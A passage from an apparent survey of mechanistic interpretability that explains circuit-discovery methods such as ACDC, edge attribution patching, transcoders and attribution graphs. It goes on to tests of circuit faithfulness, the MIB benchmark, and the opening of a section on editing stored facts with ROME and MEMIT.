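3. Delete the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the smaller graph's predictions are from the full model's. Otherwise restore the edge.

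GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On these prompts, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the 68 covered all five types of component in their circuit.

The circuit ACDC finds depends on how it replaces activations, the threshold, and the order in which it tests edges. On small transformers that implement a known algorithm, it recovered the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely unless the threshold was very low. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the other still works, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The finished circuit therefore shows only one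 of the two routes.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge, and the number of edges grows quickly with model size. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to edges, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

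The input to a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ therefore changes that input by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. If $M$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, then to first order

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M,$$

where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes supply all the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. Each edge then costs only a dot product, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

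The scores are poor estimates of individual effects. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared them with the results of patching each edge and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. EAP nevertheless matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because choosing edges requires a good ranking, not accurate magnitudes. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect too, which weakens the comparison.

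EAP has a more basic problem where the gradient is zero. Suppose the metric is $M = \min(z, 1)$, with $z = 3$ on the clean prompt and $z = 0$ on the corrupted one. Corrupting $z$ lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, but $M$ is flat at $z = 3$, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Every edge gets a score of zero if the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean run.

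Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging gradients at $m$ points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. If $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted token vectors, the score of their method, EAP-IG, is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

In the example, suppose $z$ rises evenly from 0 to 3 along this line and $m = 5$. The gradient is 1 at $z = 0.6$ and 0 at 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The average gradient is 0.2, so the score is $(0 - 3) \times 0.2 = -0.6$. The true change is −1, which the estimate approaches as $m$ grows.

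Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$ on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including completing "Tirana, the capital of" with the country's name. EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits, though circuits from true patching scores were sometimes better. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP can be large in newer models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.80 for EAP-IG and 0.25 for EAP on a task in Qwen2.5-7B that requires tracking which attribute belongs to which entity. However, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that faithfulness is sometimes higher for the worse of two candidate circuits.

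Both methods usually add up an edge's scores over all token positions. This is a particular problem for facts, where the last token of the subject has a special role. Scores can also cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on the indirect object task. Preventing the cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of the data changed 3.9%. On the task of completing a year, scoring each position separately produced similarly faithful circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

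### Circuits made of features

An attention head or MLP does many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of these components shows where information goes but often not what that information is. Researchers have therefore built circuits out of features. Sparse autoencoders supply features, but they make it hard to follow a computation through an MLP because each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

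A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP itself. It receives the MLP's input $h$ and predicts the MLP's output through a much wider layer in which only a few units are active:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, with an input vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and an output vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dot product of one feature's output vector with a later feature's input vector gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which is the same for every prompt. Multiplying this strength by the first feature's activation on a particular prompt gives its contribution to the later feature on that prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) separates these two factors to analyse circuits through MLPs, and trains transcoders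 on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the approach. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuit, because one feature can stand for a signal that many layers would otherwise repeat. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

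Since a replacement that is wrong half the time is a weak basis for explanation, the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add an *error node* wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they freeze the attention patterns and layer-normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the original output.

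After this freezing, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. The researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate answers. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input. As a made-up example, suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 1.0 from a "state" feature and −0.4 from an error node. Its input is 3.6, and halving the "Dallas" activation should reduce it to 2.1. The −0.4 has no explanation, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the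 researchers prune them, typically removing about nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the behaviour explained.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

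The researchers grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step inference and a shortcut.

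They then tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those that promote a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting features made it answer with something other than a capital. Finally, they took "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed the "Texas" features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

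The swap is the most convincing test, because damage alone would not produce the correct capital of a different state. It shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. The example was also chosen from the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

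Ameisen and colleagues found two parallel routes in the 18-layer model for completing a simpler fact, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One route begins at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other begins at the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either route strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other route. This resembles Geva and colleagues' account, in which information about the relation and the subject reaches the last position separately. The graph is least clear at the name, where the model retrieves information about Jordan. The researchers grouped a complex set of features there, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

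Freezing attention leaves a larger gap, because an attribution graph includes the information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. In the indirect object circuit, the decisive step is when four heads change the name movers' queries. An attribution graph of the example sentence would show "Mary" moving to the end but not why the model chose "Mary" over "John".

### Comparing circuits before and after an edit

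Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used ACDC to find circuits for facts, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They scored each edge $e$ by how much its removal reduced the log-probability of the right answer $o$, given a subject $s$ and relation $r$:

$$S(e) = \log P_G(o \mid s, r) - \log P_{G \setminus e}(o \mid s, r).$$

The researchers removed edges by setting them to zero and discarded every edge that scored below a threshold. They built each circuit from facts the model got right about one relation, such as a country's language, then tested the circuit alone on other facts of the same kind.

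The full model ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens 98% of the time on the facts used to build the circuits. The circuits, which contained less than a tenth of the model's edges, did so 73% of the time. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the test facts. Results varied widely between circuits. The language circuit lost no accuracy, while accuracy on the colour inside a fruit fell from 100% in the full model to 20% in the circuit.

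Some circuits did better than the full model on new facts. When the task was to name a landmark's country, the score rose from 16% for the full model to 36% for the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. A less interesting possible explanation is that the scoring rule also discards any edge whose removal makes the right answer more likely. Selecting a circuit this way can make the model's own mechanism look more effective than it is.

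Two attention heads in layer 14 were important for completing "The official language of France is". One attends to the relation and writes words such as "language" at the last position. The other attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Both feed the MLP in layer 17, after which "French" is the model's top candidate.

The researchers also examined a fact about a "controller" before and after changing the answer to "Intel". Before the edit, one head in layer 15 copied "controller" to the end of the prompt. After they applied ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in a single MLP, the same head extracted "Intel" from the subject's position. Fine-tuning the first MLP instead made it promote "Intel" so strongly that this answer dominated all later layers. After either edit, the model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

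Changing the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China caused a related failure. Asked for the currency of Mugler's home country, the edited model answered "China". A head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted the edited country instead. In these cases, the edit seems to have added a strong signal to the existing circuit without connecting the new fact to the model's other knowledge. However, the evidence is a few worked examples in models from 2019.

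Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, turned this comparison into a search method in September 2026. An attribution graph contains many unlabelled features, and it is not obvious which of them concern a given fact. Circuit-Diff changes the fact and looks for the features that change with it. For the Eiffel Tower, the steps are:

1. Edit the model to place the tower in Rome, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several MLP layers.
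2. Build attribution graphs for the same prompt in the original and edited models, using the same transcoder for both.
3. Mark features that appear only after the edit as candidates for "Rome", and those that disappear as candidates for "Paris".
4. Discard small changes. The cut-off is the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, which the edit should have left alone.
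5. Rank the rest by the change in activation multiplied by the change in influence on the answer.

Step 4 is essential. Across 500 edits to Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph counted as having appeared, but only 14.0% had gained activation by more than the cut-off. Of the original graph's nodes, 27.2% disappeared, but only 3.2% had lost activation by more than the cut-off.

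To test whether the selected features affect the answer, Friedman and Song changed them in the *unedited* model for 24 facts. They compared the top 5% with equally many features chosen simply for their influence in the ordinary graph. The figures show the median change in the answer's logit, relative to the average token:

| | Circuit-Diff | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no cut-off | 9.98 | 5.90 |
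| Raise the new answer, with cut-off | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no cut-off | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with cut-off | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The method therefore helps find features for the new answer, but the simpler ranking is as good or better for the old answer, which is the fact the model had learned. Friedman and Song also multiplied activations by up to eight and reported each set at its best setting, so the figures show what the features can do, not how much they contributed to the edit.

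In the Eiffel Tower example, the new features concerned ancient Rome, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy, while those that disappeared concerned the Louvre and the French Revolution. Many of the new features were at the end of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers that MEMIT rewrites. Those that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model produces its answer. This shows where the edit wrote the new fact and where the model read out the old one, but not where the old fact was stored. Some features also appeared in about a dozen unrelated edits, which suggests that they respond to MEMIT itself.

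The transcoder adds further uncertainty because it was trained to imitate the original model, not the edited one. After an edit, the share of the computation that ran through features instead of error nodes fell by a median of about 0.3. Friedman and Song tried fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model, but this did not restore the share, so they kept the original transcoder. The transcoder may be unable to represent the features that the edit affected most.

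### Choosing a method

The costs below are for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, or for a single prompt where the method needs only one.

| Method | Main cost | Worth using for |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | One patched run per connection, plus the researcher's time | A specific hypothesis, such as what controls a head's query |
| ACDC | About 32,000 forward passes in GPT-2 small | Small models or graphs that are already small |
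| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | A first screening of all edges |
| EAP-IG | In theory, $m$ times the cost of EAP | Circuits of heads and MLPs in larger models |
| Attribution graph | Training transcoders, then one backward pass per node traced | Intermediate concepts on a single prompt |
| Circuit-Diff | One edit and two attribution graphs | A shortlist of features related to one fact |

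EAP-IG is usually worth the extra running time over EAP. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, it took less than twice as long. Both methods require a corrupted prompt that matches the clean one token for token, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such prompts can be hard to write. ACDC remains useful as a second step. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

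Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, but many studies can share one set. With existing transcoders, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs on one GPU for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Circuit-Diff adds little computation, and testing its features took a median of 0.42 GPU-hours per fact. For studying how a model recalls an existing fact, though, the ordinary graph's influence ranking is the better starting point, because it requires no edit and did at least as well at finding features that suppress the old answer.

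## Checking that the circuit found is the one the model uses

Circuit discovery always returns some set of components, so researchers have to check whether the model uses it. They test for three properties. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for that behaviour, and *minimal* if it contains nothing else.

### When sufficiency and necessity disagree

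Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four ways to test a circuit. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by either of two paths, A and B, and a researcher proposes A alone as the circuit:

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected if the circuit is right | Result for A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The answer disappears | The answer survives through B |
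| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The answer returns | The answer returns |
| Clean | Corrupt everything else | The answer survives | The answer survives |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The answer stays wrong | The answer returns through B |

A passes both tests of sufficiency (the middle rows) and fails both tests of necessity. If the model needed both paths at once, A would fail the sufficiency tests and pass the necessity tests. Miller and colleagues compare seven earlier studies, each of which used one of the two sufficiency tests as its main method. Corrupting everything else is the stricter of the two, because restoring the circuit lets the clean signal travel onwards through connections outside it.

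Completeness requires more. Let $F(X)$ be the model's performance when only the components in $X$ are intact, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components,

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K).$$

In the example, if $C = \{A\}$ and $K = \{A\}$, removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it fails. The model still answers through B, so the circuit is incomplete.

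A circuit is minimal if removing each component $v$ makes a clear difference once some set $K$ of the other components has been removed. The set $K$ is needed because components can be redundant. In the complete circuit $\{A, B\}$, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B has been removed destroys the answer. Researchers can test only some of the possible sets, since even the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million subsets.

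Faithfulness is usually a fraction. With $m$ as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ as the model with every component replaced, a common definition is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Some studies report the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, which can give a very different score. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and replacing all its activations with those from a prompt with the opposite answer gives −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 scores 0.5 by the first formula and 0 by the simpler ratio.

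A score of 1 means a match, so a higher score is not always better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small 2023 model, that scored 3.48 on one type of ambiguous sentence. The score slowly approached 1 as the researchers added more features, which suggests that the original circuit left out parts of the model that work against the answer.

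### What replaces the rest of the model

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the logit difference in the original study. Small changes to the method moved the score:

- Removing edges instead of nodes raised it substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of an average over many prompts lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
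- Replacing activations outside the circuit at every token position, without regard to the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.

The version with edges at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%. If the original researchers had used it, they might have chosen a different circuit.

The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% does not mean that the circuit matches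 the model on most prompts.

The replacement value also determines how much of the model's behavior the circuit has to account for. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries. Replacing it with an average, or with an activation from a similar prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. In the indirect object task, the answer to every prompt is a name, so these two replacements can leave intact the mechanism that makes the model produce a name and test only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for researchers who want to include that mechanism.

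Whether an edge belongs to the correct circuit can depend on how its value is replaced. One example is a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Those positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the model. This explains why ACDC had seemed to do poorly on such models when it used activations from corrupted prompts. The correct circuits it was compared against had been defined by setting values to zero. When they were defined by the same method ACDC used, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered them perfectly.

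### Comparing methods on the same tasks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that fixes the prompts, replacement inputs and metrics so that results can be compared. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding individual variables. Both use indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The variable track adds facts about cities. The main models are GPT-2 small (2019) and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B (all 2024).

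In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against size and calculate two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains at most a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits strongly favour the right answer. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is 0 when they match the full model at every size. If circuits recovered nothing until they contained half the edges, and then improved steadily, the CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

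Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, so they could score how well each method separates the true edges from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first three columns below show CMD (lower is better), and the last shows this score.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
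| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Scoring whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with varied inputs, the version described in the previous section, did best on average across both areas. Whole-node circuits did worse because each node brings in many edges. Patching each edge exactly was sometimes worse than estimating its effect, perhaps because exact patching takes so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, which can poorly predict the effect of removing many at once.

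In the last column, EAP-IG with varied inputs did worse than plain EAP. This suggests that the other columns, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour, don't show whether it has the right edges, though this evidence comes from only one small model. Another limitation is that circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges take up only 1% of the size axis, even though published circuits are often that small. ACDC's circuit for completing a year, for example, had 68 edges, about 0.2% of the total.

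*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported eight new methods from three teams and found no clear winner. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods, which raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on the name task to 2.43, from 1.85 with EAP-IG. The higher score does not mean the circuits are more faithful, because circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits had a very low CMD on the name task in all four models, but a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

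### Testing a variable by swapping its value

The variable track tests whether part of a state holds a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For example, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a researcher has found the part that holds the carry, copying that part from the second calculation into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

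The leading method in the original benchmark, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a set of directions so that swapping the state's coordinates along them has the predicted effect. Other methods learn to select from existing units, either the ordinary dimensions of the state ("neurons") or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers:

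| Variable | Whole state | Autoencoder features | Neurons | DAS | Better of two new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 53 | 64 | 68 | 75 | 84 |
| City's country | 47 | 50 | 53 | 58 | 70 |
| City's language | 47 | 55 | 58 | 63 | 72 |
| Position of the right choice | 46 | 58 | 66 | 77 | 81 |
| Carry in addition | 35 | 38 | 47 | 54 | 53 |

Autoencoder features did worse than neurons in every row. At the best single layer in Gemma-2, they were a point ahead on a few variables, but Mueller and colleagues found no general advantage. This tests selecting features for a variable the researcher has already named, so autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

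The carry results were weak for all methods. The models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a form these methods miss. The new methods pass the state through a nonlinear function, and one of them also uses a small neural network during training. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

Checking that a patch produces the exact predicted answer is a stronger test than checking that it has some effect. For example, Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count objects. They took an image of a rectangle and two squares and removed the squares, so that the model counted one object. Then they copied in the rectangle's middle-layer state from the original image. If that state held the total, the model should have answered 3, but its answer never went above 2. The state therefore affects the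 count but doesn't hold its exact value.

The same model has a separate token that collects information for the final prediction. A probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token from one image to another changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite the copied information.

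### Opening a dormant path

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. If $v$ is a unit direction, copying the value along it from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v.$$

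In a toy network, an input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third value unchanged. Copying from input 5 into input 1 along this direction changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had copied the input, because variation in the disconnected first value activated the dormant second one.

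This can happen in many ways in a transformer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so changing the hidden values along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on the MLP's output. A training method such as DAS can combine one of those directions with a dormant one. In an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the indirect object circuit, Makelov and colleagues found such a combined direction for the position of a name. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and found a direction there whose role they confirmed with further experiments.

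To detect a misleading direction, Makelov et al. (2023) remove the part of it that cannot affect the MLP's output and check whether the patch still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject genuine directions. In the toy network, the third value is clearly the right one to patch, and its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the original direction fails the test.

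This counterexample works only because the shortened direction has a length below 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to unit length and expect this to strengthen the objection, but rescaling weakens it. The rescaled direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives 5 again. Shortening and rescaling the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same vector, so that direction also passes the test. The toy network reads only one direction of its hidden state and is too simple to settle whether the test is reliable.

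Wu and colleagues' other arguments do not depend on this calculation. They regard these directions as a real part of how the network represents information, since activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps along the disputed MLP directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model itself solved the task 91.6% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in logit difference, which can show an effect even when the answer stays the same.

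The two sides partly disagree about what the method is for. A dormant path may be good enough for changing the output, but it is wrong to claim that the model normally uses that path to compute its answer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even perfect scores may leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to list every possible circuit. They trained one to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This function has more than one natural algorithm:

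$$(x \text{ OR } y) \text{ AND NOT } (x \text{ AND } y), \qquad (x \text{ AND NOT } y) \text{ OR } (y \text{ AND NOT } x).$$

The two algorithms produce the same outputs from different intermediate values. When both inputs are true, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate values under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

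The circuit counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a different circuit. A circuit also only had to reproduce the output, so two redundant paths would each pass separately, even though the right explanation may include both. Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for most of the facts they studied in language models, and a complete circuit would contain all the paths the model uses. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had to pass interventions on the intermediate values.

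Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. This is reasonable when two circuits lead to the same predictions about every intervention that matters to the researcher. If the circuits imply different places to edit, the researcher can try both.

A second reply is that an explanation should account for every state in the network, or show that the states it omits make no difference, and should pass several kinds of test. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and one extra node is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.

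Third, tiny networks may be unusual. Training the network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to four gates, and language models learn far more tasks than that. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Researchers don't know how often they would find conflicting explanations in a language model, because they can't list all the candidates.

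### Features close to the cutoff

Another source of instability in attribution graphs is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a feature appears. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features at each position and set the rest to zero.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring of three features, whose scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, an attribution graph predicts that the second feature will fall from 3 to 2.8. Instead, it drops to zero, and the third rises from zero to 2.9. The graph misses nearly all of the change because it is computed with the set of active features held fixed.

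In five public pairs of autoencoders for three small Pythia models from 2023, switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change. The problem was much smaller in an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, because its features can appear gradually.

Li corrected the prediction by adding the expected changes to all the scores and then selecting the top $k$ again. In one pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would score 1. But a graph that predicts feature changes more accurately can predict the model's output less accurately. When Li put the predicted features back into the model, the correction raised the average error on choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject from 0.146 to 0.285, compared with 0.237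 for predicting no change. Features that swap places make a large difference to the autoencoder's reconstruction, but in the real model, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels much of that difference.

Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also changes the graph. When Li expressed one run's features as combinations of another's, the second run's full graph could reproduce 85% of the first run's, by squared size. With only the second run's active features, it could reproduce 47%. Adding the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, while adding a random tenth recovered 11%. It is therefore worth checking features just below the cutoff before treating a difference between two graphs as a difference in mechanism. To learn the effect of a few particular interventions, it is better to run the model again, which was also faster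 than the corrected prediction in Li's tests on a graphics processor.

### Controls to run

A circuit's score means little without a comparison. The basic control is a set of random circuits of the same size, tested with the same replacement values. Random edges rarely form a working route from input to output, so a more demanding control keeps most of the proposed circuit and replaces some of its edges at random. If the method trains an intervention, the control should train one in the same way at random sites. When Wang and Veitch did this, their apparent evidence for where truthfulness is located largely disappeared.

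Researchers should choose the circuit on one set of prompts and test it on another that differs in content and form. Mueller and colleagues' hidden test set for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Miller and colleagues found that sentence structure also matters, since the circuit for this task scored consistently higher with one order of the names than with the other. Researchers should therefore report the range of scores across prompts as well as the average.

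A third control, for probes and trained directions, is to shuffle the labels and train again. For example, each city could get a random continent, which it keeps in both the training and test prompts. If the method can still predict the false continents, or find a swap that makes the model name them, it can memorise arbitrary labels, so a high score with the true continents is weak evidence that the model represents them. This control is especially important for flexible nonlinear methods, such as the new ones Arad and colleagues report.

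## Changing a stored fact in the weights

Patching and circuit tests show how a model uses a fact while it processes a prompt. Changing the fact permanently requires changing the model's weights. Most locate-then-edit methods change the second weight matrix of one or more MLPs. They compute the change with a formula instead of ordinary training, and the formula depends on an assumption about what that matrix does.

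### The MLP as an associative memory

Meng and colleagues treat an MLP as a lookup table. The whole vector of activations inside it, $k = \sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, is one key, and the second matrix, written $W$ from here on, maps that key to the value $Wk$. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.) *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) instead describes the process neuron by neuron. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and adds its corresponding column of $W$ to the output.

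One matrix can hold many pairs of whole-vector keys and values. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ the matching values, the best matrix minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

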